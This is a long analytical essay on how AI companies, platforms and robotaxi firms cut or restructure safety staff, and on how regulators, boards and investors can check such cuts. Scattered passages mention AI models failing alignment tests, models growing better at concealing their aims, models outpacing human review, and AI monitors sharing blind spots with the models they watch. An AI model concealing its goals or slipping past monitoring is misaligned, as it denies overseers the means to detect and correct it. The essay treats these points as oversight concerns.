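In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

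The two accounts agree on much of what happened. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and the Financial Times did not claim that the work had stopped. The Next Web found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts disagree about whether several specialists who report to one executive are still a team.

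Most of these posts count as reassigned rather than ended under the method used for robotaxis. But the move may have left nobody considering the risks together. Somebody needs to, because a model that falls just short of the danger threshold in both hacking and self-improvement could be more dangerous than one that passes a single threshold. Jain may now do this, but if she doesn't, nobody else is clearly responsible for it.

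The arrangement was also less new than it seemed from the headlines. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had already distributed preparedness work across several teams. The previous head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had just moved to a healthcare team, and his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. OpenAI announced neither move at the time. Either OpenAI rebuilt a central team for Scandinaro and then split it up again, or the Financial Times reported the end of a team that had been largely dispersed for more than a year.

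### One safety team or several

People who favour a separate safety team argue that safety staff need independence. A tester whose manager also has to meet a launch date has a reason to describe a worrying result as minor. A separate team can disagree without disappointing its own boss. It is also clearly responsible for the warnings it gives, so if a model later does harm, regulators and employees know whom to ask about what the company knew.

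A safety team needs power as well as formal independence, because a separate team without power may write excellent assessments that nobody acts on. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person at OpenAI with a safety role "who was empowered at all".

The case for embedding safety staff with developers is that the staff learn about problems sooner. They know which parts of a model have changed, can test it during training, and can ask the engineers they work with to fix flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar reason for the 2026 changes, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. According to The Next Web, many security departments have made the same change and considered it an improvement.

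Which arrangement works better depends on whether a company is more likely to miss a danger or to ignore a warning. Suppose a separate team finds 60% of serious problems and gets 90% of its warnings to someone who can stop a release. That person then hears about 54% of the problems. Embedded staff might find 80%, but if managers with deadlines let only 60% of the warnings through, the figure falls to 48%. If the embedded staff report to a head of safety who has no deadline, and 85% of their warnings get through, it rises to 68%.

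OpenAI's description of its new structure is closest to the last of these. It would work that way only if Jain controlled the specialists' pay and promotion and could stop a release over the objections of the people who built the model. An organisation chart can't establish whether Jain has these powers, and what happens after the next bad test result will be much better evidence.

### Was the listing the reason?

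The investor explanation rests mainly on timing. OpenAI was preparing for a listing when it reorganised Preparedness, a change the company called streamlining, according to The Next Web. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI had closed Sora, its video app. Its annualised revenue was about $40 billion, behind Anthropic's estimated $47 billion. A company in that position would want investors to see it as disciplined.

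OpenAI did not act as if it wanted investors to notice the closure of its Preparedness team. Closing Sora was a visible way to show focus, but the Preparedness closure became news because the Financial Times reported it, and OpenAI then denied that the team had gone. Platformer broke the news about the mission alignment team, and Bloomberg reported the end of the superalignment team. A robotaxi company that wants credit for an empty driver's seat announces it. OpenAI mostly got criticism for its closures, and it disputed the latest one. It might have described the change differently to investors in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

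The departures that same summer extended well beyond safety. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists people from revenue, operations, applications, ethics and safety, and quotes a source who considered the exits a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. One person on the list, Fidji Simo, who ran applications, stepped back because of illness. Several others had worked on safety or ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the internal group that decided which safeguards a model needed. That looks like a high share, but an outsider can't tell whether safety lost a larger share of its executives than other departments without knowing how many each had.

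The Hugging Face incident had also given OpenAI a strong reason to reorganise its safety work, whatever investors thought.

Dates alone are especially weak evidence in this industry because AI companies raise money so often. OpenAI's AGI readiness team closed in the same month as a funding round, but Brundage's resignation triggered the closure. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post, compares the timing of Anthropic's safety decisions with its valuation. The company had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion and still had it at $183 billion, but removed it at $380 billion. The post does not claim that the valuation caused the change. When a company's value keeps rising, nearly everything it does will coincide with a record valuation, including its later decisions to slow down.

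Another version of the investor explanation is that OpenAI weakened its safety staff so that they could not delay products before the listing. OpenAI would have had no reason to publicise this, so its silence and denial don't count against this version. But if it were true, we would expect fewer delays, and OpenAI had more of them over the next two months.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Earlier closures at other companies fit a hurry to launch products better than an attempt to impress investors. In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with around seven. Microsoft cut the rest during layoffs of 10,000 people, less than 5% of its workforce, so the team lost a far larger share of its staff than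 the company did. Platformer had a recording of an executive telling the team about pressure from senior leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules that the team had helped designers follow.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November, The Information reported. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring safety closer to development, the same argument Brockman would make three years later. The change came during Zuckerberg's "Year of Efficiency", but because the staff stayed on the payroll, it cannot have added much to the savings that investors had welcomed.

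xAI may have had few safety staff to cut. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company that never hires safety staff has no team to close, so a list of closures makes it look better than a competitor that built a large team and then split it up. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The very small AI safety team did not stop investors from buying, though most of them were probably more interested in rockets and satellites.

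### Three decisions to slow down

About a week after OpenAI reportedly ended Preparedness, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. The conclusion drew on tests from the previous few days, so staff did at least some of this work under the new arrangement. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

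On 18 August, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety, though customer products and smaller training runs continued.

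OpenAI had already committed to such a pause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds. This makes the pause weaker evidence of what its managers wanted in August, but good evidence that the commitment still had force without a central team. The managers could easily have called the test results ambiguous and put off the pause until after the listing.

The Next Web had proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced the next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. The next case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September. Jain publicly explained that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, but Reuters credited the Wall Street Journal with the news, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have announced it unprompted. The decision suggests that the head of safety, or somebody she could persuade, had the power to stop a product.

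Anthropic, by contrast, announced its delay after its shares had begun trading. It submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and published them on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the purpose was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay.

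By then Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion, so the delay could not help it sell those shares. If managers had expected the news to raise the offer price by even 1%, they could have expected to bring in about $800 million more by announcing it before the listing. The order of events suggests that Anthropic did not use the delay as a selling point. It may have waited because investors would have disliked the news, or it may have made the decision later.

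Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market, so the share price won't settle this question.

### Can restraint impress investors?

Safety spending can be a costly signal, and a pause costs more than paying safety staff. A pause might persuade investors that a company is careful and so less likely to suffer a ruinous accident, but it can also advertise the model. When OpenAI released Astra to a wider public, it planned to give only a handful of partners its most advanced hacking abilities. Customers could infer from this restriction that Astra was good at hacking, and Fortune reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue at the time. In 2019, OpenAI had similarly withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous and released the model in stages.

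The reason for a delay matters because calling a model too powerful is flattering, while admitting that it deceives its makers doesn't help sell it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence of real restraint than the slower release of its predecessor.

Delay may also reverse Spence's condition, because it costs a company least when its new model would add little revenue. For a company with $40 billion of annual revenue, a six-week delay costs about $460 million if the model would raise revenue by 10%, but only about $46 million if the model is disappointing and would raise it by 1%. In the second case, the company can present an engineering failure as caution. Before giving credit for a delay, investors should check whether the model was otherwise ready, for instance by looking at published test results or at sales after release.

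It also matters how much the delay slows the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The delay is therefore a weak signal that Anthropic will give up its position in the race, though six weeks can still be useful for security work, which was the delay's stated purpose.

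### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its listing document, makes safety part of the pitch to investors from the first page. It presents the company's legal form, which requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit, as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. It also warns investors about the company's products at unusual length. Mills reported that its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

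Lawyers write long lists of risks partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the details of a list are more useful than its length. Anthropic wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaving models could undermine that work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their aims. It also told investors that models may act faster than human reviewers can monitor, and that capabilities may advance faster than the safety measures for them.

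Musk presented the absence of a human monitor to Tesla's investors as an achievement, while Anthropic listed the shrinking role of human reviewers as a danger. The difference is evidence against the idea that AI companies present the removal of safety staff as progress.

Yet the same document makes automation attractive to investors. In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to competitors if this fails. Investors who accept that plan will welcome models taking over research from people. Safety research could then employ fewer people without anyone deciding to cut staff.

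Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and had told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its own training run. If that reading of the filing is right, Anthropic did so even though it expected restraint to worry investors rather than attract them.

The figure of 5,300 employees, which EconoTimes took from the filing, covers the whole company. Investors can't tell from it whether the safety teams have grown or kept pace with the models they test.

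### Fewer days and more software

A company can reduce safety work without closing a team by giving the team less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. Suppose 20 testers used to have 60 working days for each model and now have five. Their total testing time falls from 1,200 person-days to 100, a 92% cut, although the headcount is unchanged. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices remained rigorous and that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair.

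Shorter testing isn't always worse. Software can run thousands of standard tests at once, so work that took weeks may now take an afternoon. It can't as easily speed up the work of identifying dangers nobody has tested for, or of questioning an existing test, as OpenAI's staff did with Astra. An outsider should therefore ask what work the testers stopped doing as well as how long they had.

In the same month OpenAI also narrowed what it promised to test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, welcomed its revised Preparedness Framework overall but pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test models after extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Someone who wants to misuse a model might give it that training, so skipping the test could make a dangerous model look safer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier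 model.

Companies are also replacing some human checking with AI. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step, and more powerful AI systems investigate anything suspicious. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert is in the most serious category, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

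OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so it is not doing this to save money. If that computing cost $1 billion a year, the monitoring would cost $200 million, enough for about 170 employees at Anthropic's average pay. A team of that size could not read everything the models do, so the monitoring is mostly new oversight rather than a cheaper version of the old kind. Before August, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

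But the people who remain become more important. As with remote assistants, knowing how many there are is of little use without also knowing their workload, which here is the number of alerts.

AI monitors can also share the weaknesses of the models they watch, just as Meta's software for measuring prevalence may miss the same posts as its moderation software. A company that wants to replace human testers could hide known failures among ordinary work and compare how many the testers and the software each catch. If the testers find serious failures that the software misses, the company needs to keep the testers, even if the software catches more overall.

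## What boards, investors and regulators can require before a cut

An AI company is unlikely to compare its human testers with its software, or to publish the result, unless somebody requires it. Regulators already make some companies disclose their staffing or produce evidence before staff leave, and investors can sue over misleading claims. But an investor can agree to pay a company for removing its safety staff, so boards and investors have to prevent this in their own contracts.

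### Making companies disclose their staff

The EU's Digital Services Act, which is in force, requires the most regular reporting. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year how many people moderate their content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. Outsiders know from these reports that X went from 2,294 moderators to 1,059.

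A company can comply and still look better staffed than it is. A moderator who reads French and Dutch may appear under both, so adding up the language totals counts that person twice. The figures can also include people who mostly review posts from outside Europe, as X's probably do. Reporting hours worked on EU content would correct both errors. The reports also come out months after a cut, so they can't prevent it.

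Australia's eSafety Commissioner can ask more precise questions through legal notices under the Online Safety Act 2021. It used one to learn how many safety staff X had on the day before Musk bought it. The easiest way for a company to evade a notice is to answer vaguely. In 2023 the regulator fined X A$610,500 for its answers to an earlier notice about child sexual abuse, which included questions about how many safety and public policy staff remained. The fine roughly equals the annual cost of eight safety staff at the $50,000 each assumed earlier, so a company that wants to withhold information might prefer to pay it.

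Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would introduce a bill setting standards for remote assistance, covering where staff work, how long signals take to reach them and what qualifications they need. The bill would also require regular reports, which would matter most because all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. But it would have to define an intervention. Otherwise a company could merge five requests into one long session and report an 80% drop. Counting every human answer that changed what the car did would be harder to manipulate.

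A board can get better figures than any of these regulators without waiting for a law. Before approving a cut, it can ask for the hours spent on each safety function, including contractors' hours, and ask again six months later. Its auditors can check these hours against payrolls and contractors' invoices, which outsiders never see.

### Requiring evidence first

Uber took the second operator out of its test cars without having to show anyone that the cars were ready. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB pointed out that federal guidance gave no way to evaluate a self-driving system. It recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit a safety self-assessment, then judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of operators. Without that second step, a company could fill its self-assessment with general statements about its commitment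 to safety. But the NTSB can't make rules, and the federal assessments stayed voluntary for years.

Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 and is phasing in, an autonomous vehicle company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. As evidence, it needs a safety case and 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, which the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

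Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. If a company drives that far without an injury crash, then by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as 60 injury crashes per million miles, more than 20 times the human benchmark of 2.8. The mileage requirement keeps out companies that have barely tested their cars, but the decision to remove the driver has to depend on the safety case.

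The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* makes some of that evidence harder to fake. A company must report every time a test driver took over because of a system failure, even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed. It can still report fewer takeovers by classifying some as precautions, or by arguing that a design gap, like the one behind the Tempe crash, is a limitation rather than a failure.

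California doesn't set a ratio of remote assistants to cars. A company only has to explain how it decides how many assistants to have available. But emergency services must be able to reach its remote staff within 30 seconds, and a company with too few people will miss some of those calls.

Remote drivers need a state permit. The original proposal would have required one for remote assistants too. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the final rule requires only that they hold a driver's licence and complete training. The rule does not specify an American licence, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines could presumably qualify with local ones.

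Companies therefore have a reason to call their remote staff "assistants" rather than "drivers". But California defines a remote driver as someone who performs any part of the driving in real time, and it counts recognising objects as part of driving. An agent who tells a car what colour a traffic light is, as in Koopman's example, could arguably need a permit. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the same requirements for remote staff once a company moves from testing to commercial service.

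The DMV can also reverse a cut. If a company's driverless tests cause problems, the department can require a test driver in the car again under certain conditions. The company must submit data showing that it has fixed the problem before the department lifts the restriction.

### Duties to fund safety work

Platforms and AI companies don't need a permit to remove moderators or testers. Some rules instead require them to give safety work enough resources.

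Britain's regulator Ofcom has codes on illegal content that took effect in March 2025. Under the codes, large platforms, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should set targets for how quickly and accurately they moderate, and have enough staff and software to meet them. They should also plan for sudden surges in harmful posts and for the languages their British users speak. A platform can meet its targets with fewer people if its software is good. But because the platform chooses the targets, it can formally comply by setting easy ones.

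In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies promise to give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. That would cover a case like OpenAI's superalignment team, which reportedly never received its promised computing power, while a rule about headcount would not. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act's own duties bind companies whether they sign or not, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. However, the code only calls for "appropriate" resources, so a company can argue that whatever it spends is enough.

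California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about how they manage these risks and protects safety employees who report dangers. It doesn't set a required number of safety staff. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for a published framework.

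Suppose a company promises in its framework that a separate team of 30 will test every model. Under SB 53, the company can't quietly dissolve that team. But if it promises only that "qualified personnel" will do the testing, it can dissolve the team without changing the framework, so companies have a reason to be vague. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would also hardly matter to the company in the earlier model, which gained $500 million from investors. The law's protection for employees may be more useful, because they know what the vague words used to mean.

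### When a claim misleads investors

On 28 March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan, Shalina Kumar, decided which claims could go ahead in a suit by General Motors shareholders over Cruise. The shareholders alleged that GM and Cruise had exaggerated what Cruise's self-driving cars could do, and that Cruise had then concealed part of what happened in a crash in October 2023. In that crash, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet.

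At this stage the judge had to assume the shareholders' factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone committed fraud. The judge ruled differently on claims that sound similar (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw).

| Statement | Result in March 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Failed | Executives had explained that this meant no driver in the car |
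| The human was "out of the loop" | Failed | Investors could have been misled, but there was too little evidence that the speaker, Dan Ammann, knew it was false |
| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | Failed | The shareholders gave no figures for human drivers |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Went ahead against Cruise and two of its executives | Remote staff allegedly did some of the driving |
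| Accounts of the crash that left out the dragging | Went ahead against Cruise and Kyle Vogt | Vogt allegedly knew what had happened and controlled what Cruise released |

The claim that "fully driverless" misled investors failed partly because Cruise had disclosed its remote operators. The judge held that a car could need no safety driver even if 1.5 workers per vehicle intervened every few miles. On this reasoning, a company can advertise cars with no one in the driver's seat without mentioning its remote staff, as long as investors can learn about them from another source.

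The precise engineering definition of "Level 4" requires the software to do all of the driving within set conditions and bring the car to a safe stop if something fails. The shareholders alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic, which would breach both requirements. A company can't easily avoid the term, because California requires anyone seeking a driverless testing permit to certify that their cars meet Level 4 or 5.

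In February 2026 Kumar narrowed the case by dismissing the remaining claims against GM and its executives. Those claims concerned statements that Cruise could run a robotaxi business without more research. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported that GM and its executives had not made those statements. The shareholders had conceded that each defendant was liable only for its own statements, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, GM's lawyers. So a parent company's shares can benefit from a subsidiary's claims without the parent being liable for them. The shareholders then asked the judge to let them proceed as a class, Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* reported in June.

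Investors have had less success against Tesla. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over what Tesla and Musk said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. The judges took Musk to be claiming only that a driver is safer with Tesla's technology than without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that they later refused to rehear the case.

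The shareholder Denise Morand filed a newer suit in Texas in August 2025. It covers people who bought Tesla shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, according to CFO Dive. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations", Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* reported.

Neither suit covers Musk's announcement in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis had "no safety monitor in the car". That was true, but American securities law also forbids omitting an important fact if this makes a true statement misleading. Musk did not mention that other cars were following the robotaxis, whereas Cruise had disclosed its remote operators, so investors might have a stronger argument against Tesla on this point. But they would struggle to prove a loss, because pictures of the following cars appeared the same day.

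Investors can avoid these arguments by asking for a fuller statement before they invest, such as "Nobody in the car, two people in a car behind it, and one remote worker for every 12 cars."

### A better milestone clause

SoftBank's contract with Cruise made $1.35 billion conditional on readiness for driverless operation but set no numerical safety requirement. A contract between an investor and a robotaxi company could instead read as follows:

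1. On signing, the investor puts $500 million into an account that neither side can draw on alone.
2. The company receives the money once its cars have driven 2.8 million driverless miles, over at least 12 months from a start date announced in advance, with no more than three injury crashes, whoever was at fault.
3. A mile counts only if no employee or contractor was in the car, followed it or drove it remotely, and only on streets and at hours where the company offers rides.
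4. Each month the company reports the hours worked by everyone who monitors, assists, follows or collects its cars, including contractors' staff. An independent auditor checks the figures.
5. If a regulator suspends the company's permit over safety before payment, the investor gets the money back.
6. If monitors return, the company stops counting miles until they leave. If they return to more than a tenth of the cars for over 90 days within two years of payment, the company repays the money.

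The crash limit in the second point is better than a rule of no injury crashes over a shorter distance because it would fail a good car less often. Passing either test below would show with about 95% confidence that a car injures people less often than human drivers do.

| Test | Chance that a car as safe as Waymo's in 2023 passes | Chance that a car only as safe as a human driver passes |
|---|---|---|
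| No injury crashes in 1.07 million miles | 64% | 5% |
| At most three in 2.8 million miles | 97% | 5% |

The start date prevents the company from picking a lucky stretch afterwards, and the investor should be wary of allowing repeat attempts for the same reason.

In the earlier model, the immature company removed its monitors because its managers counted only the 10% risk of a serious failure before the next funding round. The new clause makes them wait. If a serious failure means losing the payment, the company removes its monitors only if

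(1 − p) × G + s > p × L

where p is now the chance of a serious failure before the money arrives. With G at $500 million, s at $10 million and L at $2 billion, the company removes them only if p is below 20.4%.

If the immature company's 40% risk is spread evenly over two years, p is about 23% after 12 months. The company would then expect to gain about $397 million from removing its monitors and lose about $451 million, so it keeps them. The mature company's risk over the same year is about 1%, so it would expect to gain about $505 million and lose only $20 million. Only the mature company removes its monitors, so investors can again treat removal as a sign of maturity.

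Waiting a year for $500 million costs the mature company about $45 million if it could otherwise earn 10% on the money, and a start-up might run out of cash first. The investor could pay part of the $500 million at the time of the cut, but less than $190 million. If the immature company received $190 million immediately and saved $10 million in wages, it would cover its expected loss of $200 million before the funding round, and managers who don't plan to stay would have no reason to wait. The clause also fails if other investors still reward the cut by more than $190 million, so one careful investor can't solve the problem alone.

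A company that finds a dangerous fault should put its monitors back the same day, but it may hesitate if doing so means repaying $500 million, so the clause allows 90 days. Without such a period, a company in Aurora's position might have refused the truck manufacturer's request to put a person in the driver's seat.

Boards can use the same definitions when they set executives' pay. Tesla's goal of a million robotaxis "without a human driver in the vehicle" would be harder to meet merely for appearances if only cars that satisfied the third point counted.

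### Headcount rules and outcome rules

A regulator could forbid the cut. In September 2026 Minneapolis was considering an ordinance that would require a paid driver in every automated car (Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). A company can't satisfy such a rule by moving its staff to another vehicle or another country. Requiring two people in each test car would have stopped Uber's cut in 2017.

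But a fixed headcount doesn't account for how many mistakes the staff still catch. If the alert monitor in the earlier example is paid $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, each dangerous mistake caught costs about $2,100. Once the car is a hundred times more reliable and the monitor is bored and less attentive, each one costs $400,000. With a fixed headcount, a company that made its cars this much more reliable would pay as much for monitors as a competitor that hadn't, so it would have less reason to invest in reliability.

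Filling a safety post also doesn't guarantee that the person in it will pay attention, as the Tempe crash showed. Companies can hire for show, too. A platform could meet a moderator quota by hiring people with little training and giving them a few seconds to review each video.

Outcome rules let the company decide its own staffing but require it to meet a set result, such as a maximum rate of injury crashes. They work well for large robotaxi fleets, because outsiders can count the crashes within months, but less well for content moderation, where the platform measures its own results and can change what counts as a violation.

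They are least useful when the harm is rare or slow to appear. If careless testing gives an AI company a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its record would look the same as a careful company's for most of that time, and punishment after the disaster would come too late for the victims.

Liability for harm, another outcome rule, may not be enough by itself. In the earlier model, a serious failure caused $3 billion of harm to other people. If the immature company had to pay for all of it, its expected loss before the funding round would rise from $200 million to $500 million, still slightly less than the $510 million it would gain from removing its monitors under the original payment terms.

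For rare disasters, a regulator has to examine the safety work as well as its results. It could require an AI company to give 60 days' notice before cutting the hours spent testing each model by more than a fifth. During those 60 days, whatever replaces the testers would have to pass the hidden-failure test described earlier, with an independent examiner choosing the failures. The company could cut the jobs if its software passed. It would get no credit for the number of testers it employed if it kept them only for show.
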